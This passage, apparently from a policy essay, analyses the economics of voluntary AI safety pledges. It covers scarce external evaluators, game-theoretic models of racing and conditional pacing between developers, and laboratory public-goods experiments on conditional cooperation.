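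Each audit may also need more people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside the company because testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a developer that accepts it will need evaluators for much longer than a pre-release test takes.

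Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, so adding testers does not add much testing. One evaluation company said that a harder cybersecurity test would require it to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

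Not everyone agrees that people are the main constraint. An August 2026 article in Fortune argued that technical talent was not what was missing, and that a law requiring independent verification would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. If so, some evaluators have spare time that they could use if they had better access, and a new adopter need not take them from other adopters.

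Conventional audit firms are another source of evaluators. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI assurance, and Avani Desai, who runs it, wrote about the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Such firms know how to check security controls and paperwork, but Brundage and colleagues consider outside scrutiny of AI-specific security risks far less developed. They expect that evaluators could soon provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance, but could not immediately meet demand from every frontier developer at the highest level. Politics may narrow the choice of evaluators further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence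 to do the most good.

This indirect evidence suggests that the price of a thorough audit will rise with demand for a year or more, while a basic one may stay affordable. No published study appears to measure what a safety pledge costs an AI developer, including in lost business and reputation, or how those costs change as rivals adopt it. An older forum post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, called the costs of outside evaluation "unclear" and cited little more than Anthropic's remark that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. That cost probably doesn't depend on how many rivals adopt.

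### Three cost patterns for six firms

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Six identical firms decide individually whether to adopt safeguards. Each adoption gives every firm 2 points, including the adopter, and gives the adopter another 3 points, perhaps from customers' trust. A firm therefore gains 5 points from its own adoption and adopts if the cost is below 5.

Each adopter's cost depends on *n*, the number of adopters. It rises gently in one version (1.5 + *n*), rises steeply in another (1.5 + 2*n*), and falls in the last (8.5 − *n*). The table gives the cost a firm would face on joining.

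| Firms already in | Gentle rise | Steep rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

With the gentle rise, adoption stops at three firms, because a fourth firm's cost would be 5.5 points and its gain only 5. The three adopters get 4.5 points each and the three outsiders get 6. If all six adopted, each would get 7.5, so a pledge that takes effect only when all six join would be better for everyone. As before, though, a holdout could expect the other five to adopt anyway, in which case they would get 6.5 each and the holdout would get 10.

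With the steep rise, only one firm adopts. It gets 1.5 points and the other five get 2 each. A pledge that requires all six to adopt would give each firm 1.5, so the five that get 2 without it would reject it. The total is highest with three adopters, at 22.5 points, compared with 11.5 with one and 9 with six. Adopters have little reason to recruit others, because each new adopter raises their benefits and their costs by 2 points each, which leaves them at 1.5. Firms that stay out get 2 more points with every adoption.

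If costs fall as more firms adopt, either none of the six firms adopts or all of them do. No firm wants to go first, because its cost would be 7.5 and its gain only 5. But once three firms have adopted, a fourth gains by joining, and its adoption further lowers the cost of joining for the last two. If all six adopt, each gets 12.5.

### Substitutes, complements and tipping

Economists call adoption decisions strategic substitutes when one firm's adoption makes adopting less attractive to the next firm, and strategic complements when it makes adopting more attractive. Adoptions are substitutes under both patterns of rising costs and complements when costs fall. They can also change from complements to substitutes, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's model once a group is likely to succeed without another adopter.

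In a 1973 article on binary choices, the economist Thomas Schelling compared the payoffs from two options for every possible number of people choosing each. One of his examples was hockey players who don't wear helmets voluntarily but would vote for a rule requiring them. The firms with gently rising costs are in a similar position, since only three adopt although all six would do better if everyone had to.

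When decisions are complements, the payoffs can cross at a tipping point, beyond which each adoption encourages the next. Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther studied this in airline security. An airline gets less from screening its own bags if a bomb can arrive in a bag transferred from a careless airline, so it has more reason to invest in screening as others do. A few airlines that start investing together can then bring in the rest, as three firms could in the falling-cost example.

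LaCroix and Mohseni advise keeping costs low until a pledge reaches a critical mass, after which cooperation becomes more appealing. This advice suits a pledge whose costs fall, or whose benefits arrive, only once enough developers have joined. If costs rise steeply with the number of adopters and benefits don't, the pledge has no critical mass to reach.

When costs rise with the number of adopters, a pledge to join once others have joined takes effect when joining costs the most. Suppose a developer promises to adopt safeguards once three others have, and adopting brings it a gain of 5. If costs fall as others adopt, its cost is 4.5, and the promise only commits it to what it would want to do anyway. If costs rise gently, its cost is 5.5, and if they rise steeply, its cost is 9.5.

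Several such promises can also take effect at the same time. If three firms have each promised to join once three others have, all three must join as soon as there are three adopters. In the steep pattern, the cost for every adopter then jumps from 7.5 to 13.5, including for those that joined early. A developer that foresees this may not make the promise. One that has already made it may hire the least demanding auditor it can find. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more auditing than the market can supply encourages such corner-cutting.

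Some existing commitments limit the risk to latecomers. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards, but only if it can do so at comparable cost. A developer with such a clause could decline if evaluators had become more expensive since its rival hired them. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluations, but makes allowance for signatories that can't find qualified assessors. Both provisions are reasonable for a single company, but if costs rise, they excuse developers just as adoption spreads. A company that is slow to look for an assessor may also find it easier to show that none was available.

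### How to keep the cost of joining down

One remedy is to let developers join in stages as the supply of evaluators grows. Suppose that, in the steep pattern, each doubling of the number of evaluators halves the part of the cost that rises with adoption. One developer adopts now and pays 3.5. After the first doubling, two more adopt, and all three pay 4.5. After the second, the last three adopt, and all six pay 4.5. No developer pays more than 4.5, whereas each would pay 13.5 if all six adopted now.

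The difficulty is deciding who goes first. In the first two stages, the first adopter gets 1.5 and then 4.5 points, while the firms that wait until last get 2 and then 6. A pledge could set the order in advance, perhaps by requiring the developers with the most dangerous models to start, and tie each stage to a date or to the number of qualified evaluators. The accord instead sets a single deadline in December. Governments can also do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors, and two members of Congress told Irwin that they were drafting a bill to arrange this.

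Staggered entry works only if the supply of evaluators grows, and pooled funding could help it grow. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund whose independent administrator selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. The proposal is mainly meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would also stop them from bidding against one another. It would not create new evaluators unless part of the money went to training. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy on the industry could pay for a substantial expansion, and suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills.

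In the steep pattern, doubling the supply twice would raise the six firms' total from 11.5 to 63 points. Together, the firms could therefore spend up to 51.5 points on training and still come out ahead, but no single firm would gain more than 9. Training evaluators is a public good, which supports the case *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes for publicly funding evaluation infrastructure. Developers could also help by committing to buy evaluations. Anthropic argues that broader outside review isn't feasible for lack of established reviewers. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with review organizations would give them a credible reason to form.

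Cost sharing changes who pays but not how many evaluators there are. Suppose all six firms split the total bill equally, whether or not they adopt. With the gentle rise, every firm then wants to adopt, and each gets 7.5, the best result available. With the steep rise, every firm also wants to adopt, but each gets only 1.5, compared with an average of 3.75 if three adopted. The sixth adoption adds 23.5 points to the total bill, of which the adopter pays only 3.9. Sharing the bill can therefore encourage too many firms to compete for scarce evaluators. It also needs a way to make non-adopters pay, which a voluntary pledge doesn't have.

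If the supply can't grow soon, a pledge for a subset of firms may do better than one for all. In the steep pattern, three firms could adopt while each of the other three contributed 2.5 points towards the adopters' costs. The adopters would get 4 points each and the contributors 3.5. Without the pledge, only one firm would adopt, and it would get 1.5 points while the others got 2 each. No adopter would gain by leaving the pledge, but a contributor would gain by refusing to contribute if the rest went ahead, so the contributions would have to be binding. If the danger is a weakest-link one, three careful developers out of six may not reduce it much.

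A pledge can also vary what each company commits to instead of which companies join. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI generally and, in the near term, a deeper one for the companies closest to the state of the art. The deeper audit relies less on what the company chooses to show and examines the organization as well as its models. LaCroix and Mohseni similarly favor separate agreements over one large package, so that a developer can sign the ones it can keep. All six companies could promise to publish their test results, which takes few outside specialists, and the scarce evaluators could concentrate on the most capable models.

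## Models of rival developers that slow down only if others do

In a stable-coalition model, a firm decides once whether to adopt a set of safeguards. AI developers can also watch one another and adjust their speed, so a developer can promise to slow down for as long as its rivals do. Formal models suggest that such a promise can hold, but only if the danger is within a certain range and a breach is detected soon enough.

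### Races in which nobody can react

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model of the AI race, teams cannot react to one another's choices. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets the full prize and the others get less, depending on how hostile the teams are. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets nothing. More teams and more hostility can both increase the danger. So can better information, since a team that learns it is behind has a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observation and coordination over time do not arise in this kind of race. No team can see a rival cutting corners and respond by doing the same, so information cannot make restraint easier.

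In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same industry resources, more of those resources go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that firms do this because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

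Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris goes further, saying that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, which would favor an unconditional pledge.

Gan calculates how much rivals slow down when one lab does. In the baseline, three equal labs each spend half their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a scenario, not from data. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three together, the others cut theirs only to 35% and the probability falls to 57%. If all three cut to 0.06%, it falls to 6%. The rivals' response to a single lab's cut lowers the probability by only about 4 percentage points, because it would have fallen to about 61% even if they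 had not reacted.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. However, each lab in the model picks one research share for the whole race, so it cannot speed up in response to another lab breaking its pledge. The conclusion therefore applies to unconditional pledges, and whether conditional ones would hold remains an open question.

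### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh finished *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing. The paper models two firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can react to the other. Speeds run from 0, a pause, to 1, a full race, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

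There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The rate at which disasters strike is the hazard, λ, which can grow with the distance above the threshold. Until a disaster, a firm with capability *A* facing a rival with capability *A′* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*A′*).

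A firm's profit rises with its own progress at the rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Suppose *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and both firms start level with it. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.05 and there is no danger. In units of its current profit rate, each firm's future is worth

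1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, at 0.1, but the hazard works like extra discounting:

1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + λ).

Racing would be worth 20 if it were harmless, but it is worth 10 at a hazard of 0.05 and 6.7 at a hazard of 0.10. At any hazard above 0.05, racing is worth less than pacing.

### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

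So at a hazard of 0.10, both firms would rather pace than race. Now suppose each must choose one of the two speeds and keep it forever.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 3.3, B: 20 |
| **A races** | A: 20, B: 3.3 | A: 6.7, B: 6.7 |

Rival developers deciding whether to slow down face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because the danger depends on the more capable firm, which is still racing.

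A conditional pledge removes the payoff of 20 for speeding up while the other firm paces. If each firm paces only while the other does, a firm that speeds up starts a race and gets 6.7 instead of 10. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. In that equilibrium, both firms pace, but if either departs, both race forever. Racing from the start is also an equilibrium, and the firms can't know which outcome to expect just because they prefer the same one.

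Fudenberg and Koh also look at strategies without punishments, in which a firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. Under the racing strategy, a firm always races. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response. Firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then move along it. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is so far below that they do better by continuing to race.

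Two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, determine which of these strategies is an equilibrium from every position. With the numbers above, they are 0.05 and 0.15.

| Hazard | Equilibrium strategies | Pledges that could hold between level firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | None |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing | Conditional |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Conditional or unconditional |

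The last column follows from what a firm can earn by racing against a rival that paces unconditionally, which is 1 ÷ (λ − 0.05) for hazards above 0.05. That is more than 10 until the hazard reaches 0.15. A conditional pledge can therefore get a rival to slow down when an unconditional one cannot, but only in the middle range of hazards. A profit-seeking rival would slow down anyway at higher hazards, and no pledge holds at lower ones. Two firms that believe the hazard is 0.04 will race even if it is actually 0.10.

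Faster safety progress helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy at a hazard of 0.10. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Delay makes a conditional pledge harder to start. At a hazard of 0.10, two equally capable firms above the threshold will pause only if they have exceeded it by no more than about 1.6 units of capability. Firms that race from the threshold pass that point after 3.2 units of time. After that, each firm would lose more by waiting than it would gain from the added safety, even if it trusted the other completely.

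The two firms could also cooperate in a way that is worse for the public than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in the middle range of hazards and with *r* + λ below α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. The example meets these conditions at a hazard of 0.10. Both firms keep to the arrangement, but the public, whose losses the model leaves out, faces a danger that pacing would have avoided.

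### When a rival can hide its progress

Developers often have more capable models inside the company than they have released. Suppose a rival sees a model only when its developer releases it, after a lag *L*, and that the model brings neither profit nor danger before then. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead for as long as both then race. At a hazard of 0.10, the general formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the cheat

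20 − 13.3 × exp(−0.05*L*).

The value of cheating is 6.7 with no lag and rises towards 20 as the lag grows. It reaches 10, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 5.8, so any longer lag makes cheating worthwhile. The same formula gives the longest lag at which cheating is not worthwhile for other hazards.

| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | None |
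| 0.06 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.14 | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| 0.16 | 4.8 | Any |

These lags can't be read as months. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.10 would be 0.58 instead of 5.8. The more important pattern is that secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. For any lag, joint racing by two level firms is also an equilibrium outcome at every hazard, in the weaker sense that neither gains by changing its own plan at the start.

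Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. That would give the few qualified evaluators more work. The limit on secrecy may be tighter than the formula implies, because a hidden model that helps its developer build the next one is valuable long before release.

### Who stops first

In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart. Only further development is dangerous in their model, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely benefit from what they have already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology beyond a definite limit. At that limit, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and want to stop too.

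If news that a firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival, each firm would rather stop second. The first to stop falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger persists until the rival finds out. If the delay is very long, both firms can keep racing until a disaster occurs. With a short delay, they still overshoot the limit, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

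Each firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In an example with *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and an average delay of 2, the two firms can agree to stop on a common date if each thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Stopping first in the hope that the other follows requires at least a 17% chance. A pledge that sets a common date therefore needs less trust than one that relies on a developer to stop first. Both percentages are low because stopping is very attractive in this example, where two firms that stop get 10 each and two that race forever get about 1.2.

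Faster monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop together. If the average monitoring delay falls from 2 to 1.25, the trust needed for both to stop on a common date rises from 9% to 11%, because a firm now loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Two firms with 10% trust could therefore stop together under the slower monitoring but would race under the faster. The problem disappears once the average delay is below about 0.8, because stopping first is then worthwhile even at 10% trust. Two developers risk this kind of standoff if both sign a conditional pledge to stop once they have verified that the other has.

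### Pledges with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira ask whether it is better to punish everyone who takes risks or only those who promised not to. In their model, two developers race through an average of *W* = 100 steps towards a prize of *B* = 10,000. At each step, they also divide a market benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays 1 per step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s* = 1.5, but loses everything with probability *p*. When *p* is 60%, the average payoffs per step are as follows.

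| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe developer gets** | 61 | 30.8 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but each gains by being unsafe. Han and colleagues find this conflict when *p* lies roughly between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33% and 78% here. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any intervention. Below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more on average than two safe ones, so risk-taking is the better outcome for the group in this model.

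Before each race, the developers can commit to safety, and the commitment binds them only if both make it. The simulations contain five strategies:

- Commit, and be safe if the other commits, but never punish.
- Commit and be safe in the same way, but punish a partner that cheats.
- Commit and then cheat.
- Refuse to commit and be unsafe.
- Refuse to commit but be safe anyway.

A developer that punishes a cheat lowers the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher also slows down, by 0.3 in one setting and by 1 in another. In a separate version, an institution punishes cheats and developers cannot. The simulated population has 100 members, who tend to copy those that earn more.

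Punishing all risk-taking can suppress too much of it or too little. When punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppresses risk-taking in much of the range where risk is below 33%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. When it slows both equally, unsafe behavior survives in much of the middle range. With voluntary commitments, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate at low risk, those that commit and punish do so in the lower part of the middle range, and those that are safe without committing do so at high risk. Some developers that break their commitments persist if punishment is inefficient. An institution that punishes only broken commitments achieves similar results, even when it cuts speeds by only 0.5.

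The penalty applies only to developers that commit and then cheat, but in the middle range the pledge's condition keeps everyone from refusing to commit. At *p* = 60%, a developer that refuses gets 30.8 instead of the 51 that two committed developers get, because its partner is then unsafe as well.

The case against over-regulation is weaker for the gravest dangers. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, not its rival or the public, so a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking for the group as a whole. It would not be worth taking if the disaster killed people, and most of the range below 33% would then call for restraint. The results also depend on enforcement, for which Han and colleagues propose legal contracts.

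### More than two developers

Han and colleagues expect their qualitative results to extend to larger groups, although they leave group commitments to future work. Extending the results even to three developers is difficult, because a developer in a pair can act safely if its partner has committed and unsafely if it has not, but a company that faces one signatory and one outsider must release the same flagship model, with the same safeguards, against both.

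Adding a third firm to the pacing example, one that races whatever the others do, leaves the other two better off racing. Suppose each firm's profit depends on the average capability of its rivals and the hazard stays at 0.10. The two firms get 4 each if they keep pacing and 6.7 each if they both race. Pacing gains them no safety, because the third firm's model creates the same danger either way. Restraint is a weakest-link public good here because the fastest developer determines the risk. A partial pledge can survive in the six-firm example of stable coalitions, where each adoption reduces the risk a little.

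The difficulty is less severe if every lab's research adds its own danger, as in Gan's model, where one lab out of three can achieve 27% of what a common rule would. But Gan also finds that rivals are less likely to follow when there are more labs. When *N* labs are moving at about the same speed, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. Below that ratio, the others speed up. Any prize is enough with two labs, but the ratio must exceed 3 with three labs and 24 with six.

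Whether additional competitors increase risk depends on the structure of the race. Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness and that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. A year later, Polborn found with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda that more firms increase the risk. Both results still count against a pledge that leaves out the developer least worried about disaster.

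If all firms are rational and see everything immediately, the number of firms may matter much less. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their limit on how far two firms push the technology also holds for any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that the last one left will want to stop too. This reasoning can fail if one signal is delayed or one firm refuses to stop, and both are more likely when there are more firms.

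### Unequal leads

Under the pacing strategy, the leader gives up its advantage by slowing down while the follower catches up. Whether it will do so depends on the size of its lead and the hazard. In the two-firm example with a hazard of 0.10, a leader at the safety threshold will wait for a follower up to about 2.7 units behind, but prefers to race if its lead is larger. At a hazard of 0.06, it will wait for a follower no more than half a unit behind. Above 0.15, it will wait however long the follower takes. A pledge that froze everyone's position would let the leader keep its advantage, but the follower would have to accept second place permanently.

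*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause. In this model, a lead has the opposite effect: it protects the leader by giving it time to discover a secret advance and respond. A follower that is six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

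The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computers. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. In Gan's example, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, so it can last only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold even at the start. The dates depend on assumed national payoffs, but the mechanism also applies to companies if they keep buying chips while they hold back their models. A conditional pledge may therefore need stricter inspection in its second year than in its first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that verification slows development but creates instability late in the race, when one developer might break away.

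These results imply that a developer with a large lead is less willing to slow down, though it would have more time to react to a rival's cheating if it did. Developers that are nearly level can agree on equal terms more easily but have less time to catch a cheat.

### Threats that rivals do not believe

In the two-firm example, the threat to race is believable between hazards of 0.05 and 0.15 because a profit-seeking firm would want to race if its rival did. A developer that cares about the public may not want to, which is the same problem that weakens participation thresholds. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms find pacing easier to sustain if they take social losses into account. That helps when both firms do so. If only one does, its rival may hope to earn 20 by racing. At a hazard of 0.10, the rival keeps its pledge only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that the other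 firm would race in response.

A milder response might be easier to believe. If B races and A immediately speeds up from 0.5 to 0.75, B's payoff falls to 10, the same as from pacing, so any speed for A above 0.75 deters B. A's response would not add to the danger, because A would still be behind B and only the leader's capability creates danger in this model. An escape clause could likewise let a developer move faster after a breach but never overtake the developer that broke the pledge. But if every advanced AI model adds its own danger, as in Gan's model of three labs, A's response would increase the risk.

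Developers could also rely less on threats by weakening the incentive to race. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to give a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that this reduces what a firm risks by losing the race. Gan's figures illustrate the possible effect. If the winner of the three-lab race had to give away two thirds of the prize, each lab would cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. No lab would have to monitor its rivals' research, but all three would have to believe that the winner would pay.

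## Laboratory experiments on conditional contributions

A conditional pledge can hold only if developers keep their safeguards when rivals do and respond when rivals don't. The formal models derive this behavior from payoffs. In experiments where people play similar games for real money, many are less selfish than the models assume but also quicker to reject an unfair deal.

### The standard game

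Most of these experiments start from the linear public-goods game. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project. A player who contributes *g* tokens ends with

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes everything alone ends with 8, while the other three get 28 each. A player loses 0.6 by contributing one more token, whatever the others do, so a selfish player contributes nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the example with two developers, extended to four players and to any level of effort.

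### How many people match others

Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four, for two decisions. The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do, then filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die throw picked one player in each group whose table would count, and the other three players' first decisions determined which row applied. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

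Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others. Thirteen students, or about 30%, entered zero on every line. Another six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Gächter (2007) points out in *Conditional Cooperation* that altruism and the pleasure of giving can't explain why people match, because neither depends on what others contribute.

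Matching alone does not keep contributions up. Suppose three players copy the average that the other players gave in the previous round, and a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens, they give 8 in the second round, 5.3 in the third and 3.6 in the fourth. The matching pledge based on rivals' average safeguards unraveled in the same way. Contributions also fall without a free rider if people give slightly less than others gave. If four players start at 12 tokens and each gives 90% of the others' previous average, their contributions fall to about 4 in ten rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that free riding and imperfect matching together explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated public-goods experiments.

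Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, found that the average contribution fell from 12.4 tokens to 0.7 in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds, with the same return of 0.4 per token. Dealing with the same people repeatedly was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. A player in this game can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the players who cooperated. Similarly, a developer that lowers its safeguards because one rival is careless also hurts its careful rivals.

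### One level for everyone

Players can do better if they negotiate first, but it matters what they negotiate about. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, ran an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. In the main version, the four members of each group differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project. They chose whether to join a negotiation, exchanged proposals for three minutes, and then decided how much to invest. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation:

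- Each member commits only itself.
- The members negotiate a separate commitment for each of them, and all must accept the whole package.
- Each member proposes a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applies to every member.

The table gives investment as a percentage of the level that would be best for the group.

| What members negotiate | Players who joined, with binding commitments | Investment with binding commitments | Investment with non-binding commitments |
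|---|---|---|---|
| Their own commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A package of separate commitments | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| A common minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum works because it gives the least ambitious member a reason to propose more. If each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member, a member who raises only its own contribution by a token pays 1 and gets 0.4 back. If the lowest proposer in a group of four raises the common minimum by a token, all four pay 1 and each gets back 1.6. Each would get back 1.2 in a group of three, which is still worthwhile, but only 0.8 in a group of two. The payoffs in the experiment were more varied, but the theory still predicts high proposals once at least three of the four members join.

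Separate commitments failed mainly because the players could not agree on them. Only 43% of these negotiations produced a deal, although the deals averaged 87% of the best level. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players the same payoffs, equal shares became an obvious solution, and packages of separate commitments did about as well as the common minimum, at 58% and 57%. A common minimum therefore seems to help most where positions differ, as they do among AI developers.

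If nobody can enforce the agreement, selfish players should invest nothing under any of the three designs. In the experiment, players who negotiated a common minimum promised 78% of the best level on average and invested 52%, while those who committed only themselves promised 65% and invested 34%. Promises had some effect, but players invested far less than they promised. Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the common minimum and by only 11 to 14 points under the other designs, so common-minimum pledges stand to gain the most from outside verification.

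A common minimum is safer than a promise to match the weakest rival because it depends only on members' proposals, so a developer that stays out cannot lower it. A member that proposes almost nothing still can, and Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that this would cripple an agreement among all the world's countries. They favor starting with a small club of major countries. The AI equivalent would be to choose the founding members carefully or disregard proposals below a set floor. Developers would also need a number to negotiate. This could be a minimum testing period, although a test can be long and still be poorly designed.

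### A shared loss and a review

In some experiments, if the group contributes too little, a catastrophe occurs and everyone loses money, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's model of AI norms. Milinski and colleagues used a game of this kind in 2008 to simulate dangerous climate change. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups in these experiments can coordinate well if they know exactly how much is needed. If they don't know this, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost certain, although people still cooperate more than they do when there is no threshold.

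The payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, show why uncertainty is so damaging. Each of five players has 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each. Each contributed chip gives every player €0.05. If the group contributes 50 chips or fewer, every player loses €20. The probability of this loss falls steadily to zero as contributions rise from 50 to 100.

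If the players knew that 75 chips were enough, the player holding the 75th would avoid losing €20 by contributing it. But when the safe level could be anywhere between 50 and 100, one more chip lowers the probability of the loss by only 2 percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player. With the additional €0.05, an expensive chip costs its owner €1 and returns €0.45, although it is worth €2.25 to the five players together. Nobody knows how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, so developers' situation is probably closer to the uncertain version of this game.

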